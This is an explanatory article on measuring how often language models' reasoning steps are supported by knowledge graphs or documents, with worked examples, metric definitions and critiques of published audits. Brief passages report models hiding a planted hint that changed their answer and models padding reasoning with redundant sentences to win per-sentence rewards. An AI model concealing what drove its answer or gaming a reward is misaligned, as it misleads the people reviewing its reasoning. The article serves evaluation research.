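# How often language models' reasoning steps are supported by an external source, and how to measure it

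## What it means for a reasoning step to be supported by an external source

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning chain, before they give an answer. Developers now train some models, known as reasoning models, to write very long chains, often called thinking traces. Many of the steps assert facts. Auditing a chain against an external source means checking whether the source supports each step. The source can be a database of facts, a set of documents or the web. The result is usually the share of counted steps that are supported.

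Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, give an example of what such an audit can find. They asked a model where JaMarcus Russell, a former American football quarterback, is from. The model correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama", but the reasoning it wrote just before the answer gave his place of birth as Tampa. Checking the reasoning against a database of facts finds this error in its only factual step, which a test that marks only answers would miss. When the researchers used graph-constrained decoding, which restricts the model to reasoning that exists in the database, the model wrote Mobile in both places.

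### Knowledge graphs, triples and paths

The database in that example is Freebase, a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph G is a set of facts stored as triples (e_h, r, e_t), where e_h is the head entity, r is the relation and e_t is the tail entity. One such triple is (JaMarcus Russell, place of birth, Mobile). *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) checked models against a version of Freebase with around 88 million entities, 20,000 relations and 126 million triples.

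Few interesting questions have their answer in one triple. Nguyen and colleagues use the question of who Justin Bieber's brother is, and answer it with two:

Justin Bieber → child of → Jeremy Bieber → father of → Jaxon Bieber

This is a reasoning path, a sequence of triples in which each triple starts from the entity where the previous one ended. Each triple is one hop, so this path has two. A path counts as valid if every triple is in the graph and the path runs from an entity in the question to the answer.

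The path doesn't include the fact that Jaxon is Justin's brother. A reader infers it from the two triples, and strictly speaking, the inference also requires knowing that Jaxon is male, which is in neither triple. So even in a simple example, the facts in a source differ from the conclusions someone draws from them.

### Four properties of a step

People who call a reasoning step "right" may have any of four properties in mind.

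A reasoning step is supported if the source states it or if it follows from what the source states. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of the field, calls this groundedness. In its example of an unsupported step, a model writes that the drummer Buddy Rich was born in Chicago, but the document it retrieved gives New York.

Support differs from truth because sources contain errors and gaps. If the document had said that Buddy Rich was born in Chicago, a step repeating that claim would have been supported but false. If the document had not mentioned his birth, "Buddy Rich was born in New York" would have been true but unsupported. In knowledge graphs, gaps are probably a bigger problem than errors. Luo and colleagues justify using a graph as a standard by noting that its facts are "usually verified", which addresses errors but not omissions. Nguyen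 and colleagues list the assumption that the graph is complete among their limitations. If a fact is missing from the graph, a checker will mark a true step that states it as invalid.

Whether a step follows from the steps before it is a separate question from whether the source supports it. In an example from Lee and Hockenmaier, a chain has established that Albert Einstein was born in 1879 and died at the age of 76, so the next step should put his death in 1955. A step that puts it in 1965 is a bad inference whether or not the source mentions his death. A good inference can also rest on a bad premise. If the model in the Russell example had gone on to write that Tampa is in Florida and that Russell was therefore born in Florida, the last step would follow from the two before it, but the source would not support it. Even when the source supports every premise, the conclusion can be wrong.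 Luo and colleagues explain reasoning paths with a case in which Alice is married to Bob and Bob is the father of Charlie, from which they infer that Alice is Charlie's mother. Both triples could be in the graph even if Alice is Charlie's stepmother.

The remaining property is process faithfulness, which is whether the stated steps reflect how the model reached its answer. Suppose a prompt contains a hint that the answer is B. The model switches to B because of the hint, then argues for B using facts from the source, without mentioning the hint. Every step may be supported by the source, but the chain is still an inaccurate account of how the model reached B.

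Researchers study process faithfulness separately, typically by interfering with the model and observing what changes. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in multiple-choice questions for 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Such figures depend on the method. In Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three classifiers gave rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% on the same 10,276 cases. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) saw faithfulness scores shift by up to 44 percentage points when they changed how they altered the input. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) compared the earlier steps that a model's predictions depend on with the steps that its text presents as premises, and found that mismatches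 were only weakly or inconsistently linked to wrong answers.

Each of the four properties can hold while the other three fail. The table shows this with variations on the Einstein example. In the first three rows, the model picks the date because a hint in the prompt suggested it, and never mentions the hint.

| Only property that holds | What the source has | Earlier steps in the chain | What the model relied on | Step |
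|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the source | Death in 1965 (an error) | Born 1879, died aged 76 | Unmentioned hint | Einstein died in 1965 |
| True in the world | Nothing on his death | Born 1879, died aged 70 | Unmentioned hint | Einstein died in 1955 |
| Follows from earlier steps | Death in 1955 | Born 1879, died aged 86 | Unmentioned hint | Einstein died in 1965 |
| Process-faithful | Death in 1955 | Born 1879, died aged 76 | A false memory of 1965, which it wrote down | Einstein died in 1965 |

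An audit against an external source measures the property in the first row, though it may provide some evidence about the others. In the Russell example, the answer "Mobile" does not follow from a birth in Tampa, so the model most likely got the answer from somewhere other than the reasoning it wrote. The audit cannot establish this, because the verdict on the Tampa step would be the same if the model had relied on Tampa and then abandoned it.

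### Two definitions of a faithful chain

These distinctions are harder to follow in the literature because researchers use "faithful" for several of them. Lee and Hockenmaier find that it most often means consistent with the input and the previous steps, and sometimes means accurate about the model's internal reasoning. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, use it only in the internal sense and call a chain "valid" when its steps are correct. Luo and colleagues call reasoning faithful when its path exists in the knowledge graph. Readers therefore need to know which definition was used to interpret a percentage of "faithful" steps.

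Nguyen and colleagues call a chain faithful if it contains no factual errors, is coherent (the conclusion of each step is the premise of the next), and leads to the correct answer. A model could violate any of these conditions on the Bieber path. If it makes Justin the child of some other man, the chain has a factual error. If it gives the two triples in reverse order, both are still in the graph, but the chain is no longer coherent. If it goes from Justin to Jeremy and then to Jeremy's daughter Jazmyn, both facts are true and they connect, but the answer is wrong because Jazmyn is not a brother.

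Nguyen and colleagues credit this list to Creswell and Shanahan's *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022), but the definition in that paper is somewhat different. Creswell and Shanahan treat a reasoning step as a pair ⟨s, i⟩, where s is a set of selected statements and i is the statement inferred from them. A trace is connected if every selected statement comes either from the given context or from an earlier inference. It is valid if it is connected and each i logically follows from its s. A system reasons faithfully if its underlying computations mirror this notion of validity. The definition doesn't require a correct answer, so a valid trace from a mistaken context can end in a false conclusion.

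The difference affects what an auditor counts. Under the three conditions, a chain of two true triples that ends at Jazmyn gets the same overall label as a chain of two invented ones. That is reasonable for checking whether a model answered a question by sound reasoning, but an auditor who wants the share of supported steps has to use the verdict on each triple, regardless of whether the answer is correct.

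For documents, *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a benchmark of human-labelled reasoning steps, uses a looser definition. A step passes if every claim it introduces is either directly supported by the supplied references or validly deduced from them alone. The deduction may combine facts from several passages or apply a rule that a passage states. The order of the steps and the final answer do not affect the verdict. Pham and colleagues call this property context faithfulness and distinguish it from process faithfulness, noting that a step can have either without the other.

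The two definitions can treat the same text differently, as in this chain of three sentences: Justin is Jeremy's child, Jeremy is Jaxon's father, so Jaxon is Justin's brother. A graph audit that looks for the path checks the first two sentences as triples and uses the third only as the answer. A document audit judges the third sentence separately, and it passes as a deduction if the passages make clear that Jaxon is a boy. The word "entirely" excludes the inference that Russell was born in Florida, because that inference depends on a claim about Tampa that no reference contains. One unsupported premise can therefore make a series of later steps unsupported, even when the logic between them is valid.

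It remains unclear how much background knowledge a deduction may use. Pham and colleagues count adding outside knowledge as an error, but nearly every inference in ordinary language needs some, even if it is only that a father's other son is a brother. Annotators presumably accept knowledge that basic, but two careful annotators could disagree about a step that relies on, say, the usual side effects of a drug.

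### Why answer accuracy cannot stand in for support

Auditors want this number partly because people and programs use the steps as well as the answers. Nwadike and colleagues name debugging, education and tool-using agents as settings where one incorrect intermediate step can do damage even when the final answer is right. A student who reads the Russell output learns a false birthplace. An agent that copies the steps into its notes may use Tampa again in the next task. A verdict on each step also helps developers find where the reasoning failed, which they can't tell from a wrong answer alone.

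Unsupported steps can also reduce accuracy. *Thinking to Recall* (2026), a study of how reasoning helps models retrieve facts they learned in training, reports that hallucinated intermediate facts systematically make final answers less correct, and that favouring reasoning chains without such facts raises accuracy considerably. However, the link between accuracy and the quality of the steps is too loose for an accuracy score to replace an audit of the steps.

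Luo and colleagues ran their system with and without restricting it to paths in the graph. On Complex WebQuestions, a set of multi-hop questions over Freebase, removing the restriction hardly changed the share of questions answered correctly, but the share of correct answers with a path that exists in the graph fell from 100% to 48.1%. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference. Nguyen and colleagues tested models without any such restriction and found answer scores about 16 points above reasoning scores on average. In the GRACE test set, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unsupported step still reached the correct answer. Pham and colleagues picked the test traces for being hard to judge, so this figure doesn't estimate the rate in everyday use, but it does show that correct answers with unsupported steps are common.

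A model can answer correctly despite bad reasoning steps because it has other ways to reach the answer. Creswell and Shanahan gave models grade-school science questions with the wrong context, taken from another question. A baseline model that wrote a proof and then an answer still got 30.0% right, compared with 64.6% when it had the proper context. Some of those correct answers were luck, since the questions were multiple-choice. The rest presumably came from what the model had learned in training.

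Nguyen and colleagues also found a substantial number of chains that had no factual or ordering errors but still ended at a wrong answer. In medicine, *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* describes one case in which Llama-3.3-70B reasoned partly correctly but answered wrongly, and another in which flawed reasoning led to the correct answer. The accuracy of the final answer reflects neither the correct steps in the first case nor the flawed ones in the second.

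An auditor can measure support on questions that nobody has answered yet, because doing so requires only the reasoning chain and a source, not the answer key needed to measure accuracy.

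## Splitting the output into steps and choosing the ratio to report

To measure the share of supported steps, an auditor has to divide the model's output into steps and decide which of them to count. Both choices can change the result a great deal. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, questions about news articles and had a larger model judge whether the article supported each sentence of its reasoning. The article supported every sentence in only 6% of the reasoning chains. When the researchers counted only the sentences most relevant to the answer, 39.11% of the chains passed. Counted individually, about 79% of sentences were supported where the model answered correctly and about 59% where it answered incorrectly. Switching to the stronger Qwen3-1.7B made less difference than changing the measure,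 raising the share of fully supported chains from 6% to 28.35%.

### Three ways to obtain steps

One option is to prompt the model to write separate steps. Nguyen and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, each with numbered steps followed by a sentence giving the answer. They treated every numbered line as a step and matched it to one triple in the knowledge graph. A program can check the resulting short chains, but the conversion loses some of the content. For example, in answering a question about the currency of the country that used the Brazilian cruzado, the model first wrote that the cruzado was Brazil's currency from 1986 to 1989. The matching triple records only that Brazil formerly used the cruzado, so the audit does not check the dates.

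A line can also contain several facts. Nguyen and colleagues found that almost every line in their experiments corresponded to one triple, but they list sentences with more than one relation as a limitation. Conversely, two lines can state the same fact. In an example about the language of the country that contains Corfu, the model wrote one line saying that Corfu is in Greece and another saying that Greece contains Corfu. An auditor who counts lines would credit the model with this fact twice.

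A bigger drawback is that asking for a numbered list may change how the model reasons, so the result may not apply when the model isn't asked for one. A reasoning model also writes its thinking trace before the list, and instructions about the list's format may have little effect on the trace.

Splitting existing text into sentences avoids this problem and works on any output. However, a sentence can contain several claims, and if the source supports only two of three, a single verdict has to cover all of them. Some sentences also depend on earlier ones. To check "He was born there in 1879" against the source, a checker needs the preceding sentences to know who "he" is and where "there" is.

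Sentence counts are also easy to inflate. Nie and colleagues trained models with a reward for each supported sentence, and report that such rewards lead models to write sentences that are correct but add nothing. To discourage this, they treated a supported sentence as redundant if its similarity score with any earlier sentence was above 0.9. An auditor could use the same test to avoid counting a repeated claim more than once.

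The third method uses a second model to rewrite the output as a list of self-contained facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, the researchers prompted a language model to list the facts in each thinking trace. They then removed facts that only restated the question, and facts that explicitly linked the question to either the correct answer or the original model's answer. One trace, for example, listed ten kings of Nepal to find the tenth. The researchers removed the fact about the tenth king and kept the other nine.

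That filter suited their study, which tested whether recalling related facts helps a model find the answer. An audit of support should probably keep the statement that gives the answer, since readers often care about that claim most. Extraction also loses the order of the argument and the inferences that connect the facts. The extractor can miss a claim, or turn a guess such as "maybe it was 2019" into an assertion. It is a language model that can make errors before the checker runs, so someone should compare a sample of its lists with the original text.

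An invented reasoning chain shows how widely the methods' results can differ: "I need to find Justin Bieber's brother. His father is Jeremy Bieber, a Canadian. Now I should look at Jeremy's other children. One of them is a boy called Jaxon, so the brother is Jaxon." In this example, the source covers the family relationships but not anyone's nationality.

| How the auditor obtains steps | Supported steps / steps counted | Share |
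|---|---|---|
| Sentences, with neutral ones counted as unsupported | 1/4 | 25% |
| Sentences, with neutral ones left out | 1/2 | 50% |
| Sentences, with neutral ones counted as supported | 3/4 | 75% |
| Extracted facts, including the answer | 3/4 | 75% |
| Extracted facts, without the answer | 2/3 | 67% |
| Numbered lines, if the model writes only the two triples of the path | 2/2 | 100% |

The only unsupported claim is that Jeremy is Canadian. If we count sentences, this claim makes the whole second sentence unsupported, even though the sentence also correctly identifies Justin's father. If we count extracted facts, it is only one of three or four. If the model had written its reasoning in numbered lines, it probably would never have included the claim.

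Extraction seems the best of the three for long traces and free prose, because each verdict then applies to one claim. Numbered lines make more sense for multi-hop questions over a knowledge graph, where the natural unit is a triple. Sentence splitting takes less work than extraction and is easier to reproduce, but it gives a meaningful ratio only if the auditor also deals with the sentences that make no claim.

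### Neutral steps, abstentions and malformed output

Such neutral steps are common in thinking traces. The traces in *Thinking to Recall* tended to contain candidate answers, relevant facts recalled by the model and plans to search, even though the models had no search tool in that part of the study. No source can support a step like "Let me check the date". Counting these steps as unsupported makes a model that narrates its plans look less accurate than a terse one, while counting them as supported lets a model improve its score by narrating more. It is therefore sensible to leave neutral steps out of both the numerator and the denominator, and to report how many there were.

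Deciding which steps are neutral is difficult. "Next I should check which team he joined after leaving Tampa" is phrased as a plan but also includes the claim that he was in Tampa. One workable rule is to call a step neutral only if deleting it would remove no factual claim from the chain.

Some chains have nothing left to count once neutral steps are removed. *Thinking to Recall* describes a trace about the year in which Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The trace only restated the question and planned a search before the model gave the right year, so its ratio is 0/0. The researchers discarded traces without facts, along with traces containing facts that their checker could not verify. This gave them clear labels but changed the sample. In a simulation on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, keeping only traces that recalled facts raised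 expected accuracy from 27.9% to 30.2%, so the traces without facts evidently differed from the rest. Long traces are also more likely to contain an unverifiable fact, so discarding traces with such facts probably favours short ones.

An abstention is a response in which the model declines to answer. It contains no unsupported claims, so there is a case for leaving it out of a ratio of steps. But if the report omits abstentions entirely, a model can raise its score by answering only easy questions. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect in the Qwen models, which abstained often and so had higher precision but lower recall. They detected abstentions by searching for words such as "sorry", "cannot", "unclear" and "unknown". This method is quick and easy to reproduce, but it could misclassify a sound chain as an abstention because it mentions, for example, the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier.

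Malformed output is text that the auditor's program cannot split into steps, for example because the model ignored the required format. Nguyen and colleagues counted a response as malformed if it did not match their pattern of numbered lines and a closing answer. Such a response may still contain true facts in ordinary prose, so a parsing failure doesn't show that the source contradicts or lacks anything in it. A second parser or an extraction model would recover some of these responses.

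In other cases only one step of a path is malformed. *FiDeLiS* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2024) counted steps with format errors in the denominator and grouped them with steps that were not in the knowledge graph. That is reasonable for measuring how many steps a program could use, but a developer can't tell from the combined failure rate whether to fix the format or the facts. When a whole response is unreadable, an auditor who wants to include it has to assume how many steps it contains, for example by using the number of hops the question requires.

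### The metrics, applied to ten responses

In another invented batch, ten questions each require a path of two triples. One response abstains, one is unreadable, and eight give a two-step path.

| Response | Number | Valid steps | Invalid steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path with both steps valid | 5 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Path with one valid step | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Path with no valid steps | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
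| Abstention | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unreadable | 1 | unknown | unknown | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 12 | 4 | 6 |

**Step validity ratio.** Sui and colleagues define this as the number of steps that exist in the knowledge graph divided by the number of all steps in the output path:

VR = N_valid steps / N_all steps × 100%

For the batch this is 12/16, or 75%. If the auditor counts the unreadable response as two bad steps, it is 12/18, or 67%.

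When paths differ in length, the result also depends on whether the auditor pools all the steps or calculates a ratio for each path and averages them. If one path has two valid steps out of two and another has three out of six, the pooled ratio is 5/8, or 62.5%, while the average of 100% and 50% is 75%. The figures differ because pooling gives longer paths more weight, while averaging weights every path equally.

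Step validity does not depend on whether the chain is complete. In the cruzado example, the model's second line repeated that Brazil used the cruzado, and the model then answered "Brazilian real". Both lines match a triple in the graph, so step validity is 100%. But the chain never states that Brazil now uses the real, which is what the question asks about, and Nguyen and colleagues classify the reasoning as incorrect.

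A valid step can also follow a mistake. A path in which JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa, and Tampa is in Florida, has a step validity of 50% because only the second triple is true.

**Path validity.** Sui and colleagues call a path valid if it is connected and every triple in it is in the graph. The share of valid paths is then:

Path validity = N_valid paths / N_all paths × 100%

In the batch, this ratio is 5/8 (62.5%) among the readable paths and 5/10 (50%) among all responses. Nie and colleagues report 6% on a similar all-or-nothing measure, which applies to the sentences of a chain but does not require them to connect.

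Path validity doesn't distinguish a path with one bad step from a path with only bad steps. Under this definition, a valid path also doesn't have to answer the question, so the path from Justin Bieber through his father to Jazmyn would count as valid.

**Precision, recall and F1.** Nguyen and colleagues sort whole responses into four groups: faithful reasoning (FR), unfaithful reasoning (UR), abstained (A) and unstructured (U), which is their term for malformed responses. They then calculate:

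Precision P = FR / (FR + UR)

Recall R = FR / (FR + UR + A + U)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision is the share of responses with a readable path that are faithful, and recall is the share of all responses that are faithful. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

A response counts toward FR only if its path is valid and its answer is correct. The batch has five valid paths, but one ends in a wrong answer, so FR and UR are both 4. With one abstention and one unstructured response, precision is 4/8, or 50%, and recall is 4/10, or 40%, which gives an F1 of 44%.

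Substituting the definitions of P and R into the formula for F1 gives:

F1 = FR / (FR + UR + (A + U)/2)

For the batch this is 4/9. An abstention or an unreadable response therefore counts as half a failure. This may be a reasonable compromise, but it has no particular justification, and it scores an abstention the same as an unreadable response.

A wrong answer is enough to put a response in UR, even if it is only less specific than the answer key. For example, Nguyen and colleagues asked a model where the main artist of a certain concert tour grew up. The model identified the artist as Rihanna and answered Barbados. The answer key has Saint Michael Parish, which is in Barbados. Nguyen and colleagues describe the reasoning as correct and the answer as incorrect, but their algorithm requires a matching answer, so the response would count as unfaithful. An auditor interested in support therefore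 can't read 1 − P as the share of paths with unsupported steps. In the batch, 1 − P is 50%, but only 37.5% of the readable paths contain an invalid step.

The same formulas can score the answers alone. Six of the batch's ten answers are correct, so precision is 6/8, recall is 6/10 and F1 is 67%. The gap between the answer score and the reasoning score is 22 points.

**Faithful reasoning ratio.** Luo and colleagues count only the questions that the model answered correctly:

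Faithful reasoning ratio = correct answers with a path in the graph / all correct answers × 100%

Six answers in the batch are correct and four of those have a valid path, so the ratio is 4/6, or 67%. This is a good measure of how often a correct answer comes with a path a reader can rely on, but the other four responses don't affect it. A system that answered only two of a hundred questions correctly, both with valid paths, would score 100%.

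This makes it hard to compare systems whose accuracy differs, because the ratio covers a different set of questions for each system. If a changed system answers more hard questions correctly, but its paths on those questions are often invalid, the ratio can fall even though no path has become worse. An auditor can avoid this by comparing the systems on the questions that both answered correctly, or by reporting path validity for wrong answers too.

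**Overlap with a reference path.** Question sets built on knowledge graphs often come with a database query that retrieves the answer, and researchers can derive a reference path from it. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Paths-over-Graph*, compare the relations in the system's path P with those in the reference path S:

Overlap = |Relations(P) ∩ Relations(S)| / |Relations(S)|

They calculate this only for correctly answered questions. The batch has no reference paths, so it has no overlap score.

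Overlap is a poor substitute for validity because a path can have either without the other. Suppose the reference path runs from Russell through the relation "place of birth" to Mobile. A path from Russell through "place of birth" to Tampa uses the same relation, so its overlap is 100%, even though the triple is false. Tan and colleagues' system avoids invented triples like this one by taking its paths from the graph, but the formula would not detect them in a model that writes paths from memory.

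Valid paths can also score badly. If the graph has a "sibling" relation, a model could go from Justin Bieber to Jaxon in one hop. This path would have zero overlap with the two-hop path through their father, against which it is measured. Tan and colleagues accept that such cases occur and interpret low overlap on correct answers as a sign that the system has found new paths.

Since the denominator contains only the reference relations, a path with many irrelevant extra hops can also score 100%. Nguyen and colleagues penalise extra hops by using an edit distance, which is based on the smallest number of steps to add or remove to turn the model's path into the reference path, or the closest one if there are several. A valid path that differs from the reference paths still scores badly. Sui and colleagues use a related measure, the coverage ratio, which is the share of reference paths that a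 retrieval method finds. It evaluates the search for candidate paths, before the model chooses any.

**Knowledge Grounded Rate and Faithful-F1.** Some metrics with "faithful" or "grounded" in the name do not score steps at all. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, classify each answer by where it came from, and give it a weight w:

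- 1 if the answer came entirely from running queries on the knowledge graph
- 0.5 if the graph supplied partial results and the model used its own knowledge to reach the answer
- 0 if the model answered from memory

The Knowledge Grounded Rate (KGR) is the average weight over all N questions, and Faithful-F1 multiplies it by the F1 score of the answers:

KGR = (1/N) Σ w

Faithful-F1 = KGR × F1

One of their example questions is which American directors have worked with winners of the Oscar for best actor. If the system finds the directors in the graph but the model decides from memory which of them are American, the weight is 0.5. The model might then keep Tom Hooper, who is British.

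KGR and Faithful-F1 can differ greatly from validity. If the ten responses in the batch came from a model without access to the graph, every answer came from memory, so both scores are zero, even though three quarters of the readable steps are in the graph. Conversely, a system could get a weight of 1 by running a query built on the wrong relation, since the answer would still come from the graph.

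Faithful-F1 has a further weakness. Because it multiplies two averages, it doesn't measure whether the correct answers are the ones that came from the graph. Suppose a system answers five questions entirely from the graph and five from memory, and gets five of the ten right, so that KGR and F1 are both 50%. Faithful-F1 is 25% whether the correct answers are the five from the graph or the five from memory, although in the second case no correct answer has any basis in the graph. A table that counts answers by source and correctness would show the difference.

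### How errors in steps compound

Step validity usually looks much better than path validity, because a path needs all of its steps to be valid. If each step is valid with probability v, and errors are independent of each other, the probability that a path of n steps is valid is:

P(valid path) = v^n

Sui and colleagues report that 67% of an existing system's steps are valid. At that rate, 45% of two-step paths, 30% of three-step paths and 20% of four-step paths would be valid. For 90% of three-step paths to be valid, about 97% of steps would need to be valid.

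Independence is only an assumption. In the batch, 75% of the steps in readable paths are valid, so if steps were independent, we would expect 56% of two-step paths to be valid. The actual figure is 62.5%, because two of the four invalid steps are in the same path. Real errors probably cluster too, since a model that knows little about a subject is likely to get several steps about it wrong. An early mistake can also cause later ones.

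Without the assumption, step validity only loosely constrains path validity. If all paths have n steps, the share of valid paths can be anywhere from 1 − n(1 − v), or zero if that is negative, to v. If 67% of steps are valid, then between 34% and 67% of two-step paths are valid, or between 1% and 67% of three-step paths. An auditor therefore needs to measure both step validity and path validity.

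Compounding also suggests a different explanation for Nie and colleagues' results. They moved from all sentences to key sentences partly because some of the unsupported sentences might be transitional or irrelevant. The share of unsupported sentences fell only slightly, from 21.03% to 19.28% for correct answers and from 40.64% to 35.75% for incorrect ones, but the share of fully supported chains rose from 6% to 39.11%. This is probably because each chain had fewer sentences to get right. If three quarters of sentences were supported and errors were independent, 6% of ten-sentence chains would be fully supported, compared with 32% of four-sentence chains. A long chain can therefore have a low all-or-nothing score even if its individual steps are not unusually bad.

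### What to report with the ratio

Two ratios can be compared only if each report states what counts as a step and how the auditor obtained the steps, including any prompt that dictated their format. Each report should also name the source and define what counts as support from it. It should give the number of neutral, abstained and malformed cases and state which of them are in the denominator.

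The score also depends on which responses the auditor selected. A score for correct answers, for chains in which every fact was verifiable, or for the best of several attempts describes only a subset of the output. In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sampled four outputs for each question and reported the maximum performance, which is likely to be higher than what a user would get from a single response.

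Readers need path lengths to interpret any all-or-nothing score. The number of chains also matters because steps in the same chain tend to succeed or fail together, so 1,000 steps from 20 chains are weaker evidence than 1,000 steps from 500. Finally, the report should state how often the checker is wrong, because none of these formulas corrects for its errors.

A report can give most of this information in a few counts. For the invented batch, it could state that eight of ten responses gave readable two-step paths, one abstained and one was unreadable. It could add that 12 of the 16 readable steps were in the graph, that five of the eight paths were fully valid, and that four of those five, and two of the other three, ended in a correct answer. A reader can then calculate step validity, path validity, the F1 score and the faithful reasoning ratio with whichever denominator another audit used.

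## Checking steps recalled from memory against a knowledge graph

A model that answers from memory writes ordinary sentences, without knowing which names and relation labels the graph uses. Before an auditor can count valid steps, a person or a program has to match each sentence to a triple in the graph. Matching errors look the same in the results as the model's errors. Nguyen and colleagues automated the matching and used it to audit six models from 2023. Those models are long out of date, but the study describes every stage of the audit, so readers can work out what its scores measure.

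### From a sentence to a verdict

One of the five worked examples in the prompt uses a question about the World Series and the team whose mascot is Lou Seal. The first step identifies the team as the San Francisco Giants, and the second connects the Giants to the 2014 World Series, so each step corresponds to one triple.

Two of the other examples are less suitable. In one, the question is which country bordering Bolivia has an army of more than 713,480 people. The steps place Bolivia in South America and list its neighbours. The answer given is Brazil, but no step mentions an army. The other example names the two members of the group Mary Mary in separate steps, so the second step does not start from the entity where the first ended. A model that imitates these examples may write chains that the audit rejects.

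To prepare the graph, Nguyen and colleagues wrote each triple as a short sentence, with the head, relation and tail in a row. They then used a language model called Sentence-BERT to convert each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. For each step of a response, their program does the following:

1. It converts the step into a vector and retrieves the ten triples with the most similar vectors. The measure of similarity is the cosine τ, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.
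2. For each of the ten triples, it compares the names of the head and the tail with the text of the step. This gives two fuzzy-match ratios, ε_h and ε_t, which run from 0 for no match to 1 for a complete match.
3. It averages the three numbers and keeps the triple with the highest score:

   Score = (τ + ε_h + ε_t) / 3

4. If the score is below 0.7, it records a factual error.

The program then joins the retrieved triples into a path and tests whether the path is coherent. The chain about the Brazilian cruzado fails this test because its second triple starts at the cruzado again instead of at Brazil.

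The last test accepts the model's answer if it contains the correct answer or is part of it, so "Greek" matches "Greek Language". Separately, the program measures the edit distance between the path and a reference path, using an algorithm that biologists developed to align protein sequences. Nguyen and colleagues got the reference paths by rewriting each question's database query to return the triples it uses, then searching those triples for routes from an entity in the question to the answer.

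### Errors in the matching

The search returns the nearest triples even when the graph contains nothing that supports the step, so only the 0.7 threshold separates a supported step from an unsupported one. A step with the wrong tail entity can pass it. Suppose a model writes that JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa, and the program retrieves the triple (JaMarcus Russell, place of birth, Mobile). The two sentences differ in one word, so the cosine might be 0.82. Russell's name matches completely. "Mobile" is not in the step, but it shares a few letters with some part of it, which might give a ratio of 0.4. With these invented but plausible values, the step passes:

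(0.82 + 1.0 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.74

The program then puts the retrieved triple in the path, so the path contains Mobile and no longer includes the claim about Tampa. If the model then answers "Mobile", as it did in Luo and colleagues' example, the audit would count the response as faithful and miss the error about Tampa.

The formula also puts little weight on the relation. If both names appear in the step, the two ratios add up to 2, and a cosine of only 0.1 is enough to reach the threshold. In the Rihanna example, the program matched the step that she was raised in Barbados to a triple about her nationality. Both statements are true, but the same rule could accept the false step "Jeremy Bieber is Justin Bieber's brother" because of the triple that lists Jeremy as his father.

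The program can also reject true steps. In another published case, the model wrote that Helen Keller died in Connecticut. The best match was a triple giving her place of death as Easton, with a score of 0.57, so the program rejected the step. The step is true, but it follows from the triple only when combined with the fact that Easton is a town in Connecticut. Using a pronoun instead of a name also lowers the score.

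Changing the threshold would only exchange one kind of error for the other. Testing the head, the relation and the tail separately would probably help more, because a perfect match on one couldn't make up for a poor match on another. The checker would still need place names and synonyms to recognise the step about Keller.

The size of the graph also affects the results. Nguyen and colleagues searched a much smaller graph than the whole of Freebase. They made it by merging the triples that the questions' own queries return. A true step that takes a different route to the answer may therefore have nothing to match, even if Freebase contains the fact. A vague or slightly wrong step is also more likely to retrieve a reference triple, because there are fewer other triples to retrieve instead.

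### Recognising a valid path

Before asking the models to write paths, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether they could recognise valid ones. They showed each model a question, its answer and a path, and asked whether the path was a valid way to derive the answer. Some paths were valid, and the researchers made the others invalid by replacing entities at random, shuffling the triples, or substituting a path from another question.

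On questions from Complex WebQuestions (CWQ), accuracy without worked examples ranged from 74.76% to 92.79%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models can recognize valid reasoning. However, accuracy here is the plain average over the four kinds of path, three of which are invalid, so a model that rejected every path would score 75%.

LLaMA2-Chat 70B rejected most paths, whether or not they were valid. It rejected more than 95% of each kind of invalid path, but accepted only 18.79% of the valid ones. Its reported accuracy is 77.96%, but would be about 58% if valid and invalid paths had equal weight. Qwen 7B had the opposite problem. It accepted 94.92% of valid paths, but also about half of those taken from other questions. The conclusion is better supported for Vicuna 33B and ChatGPT, whose accuracies with equal weights are about 90% and 83%.

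Vicuna was the most accurate model at recognising valid paths, but it had the lowest reasoning score when it had to produce its own steps.

### Results for the models of 2023

The main experiment used 1,421 questions from CWQ and 1,813 from GrailQA, another set of questions over Freebase. All needed at least two hops, and most needed exactly two. The table gives F1 scores for the answers and for the reasoning, along with model sizes in billions of parameters. The ChatGPT model was GPT-3.5-turbo, whose size OpenAI has not confirmed.

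| Model | CWQ answer | CWQ reasoning | CWQ gap | GrailQA answer | GrailQA reasoning | GrailQA gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.45 | 25.18 | 11.27 | 16.35 | 2.12 | 14.23 |
| Qwen 7B | 32.52 | 19.38 | 13.14 | 13.35 | 1.63 | 11.72 |
| Qwen 14B | 40.39 | 27.38 | 13.01 | 18.83 | 2.13 | 16.70 |
| Vicuna 33B | 44.50 | 15.92 | 28.58 | 18.26 | 0.95 | 17.31 |
| LLaMA2-Chat 70B | 49.80 | 33.98 | 15.82 | 22.05 | 2.88 | 19.17 |
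| ChatGPT (175B) | 49.85 | 37.13 | 12.72 | 23.69 | 4.17 | 19.52 |

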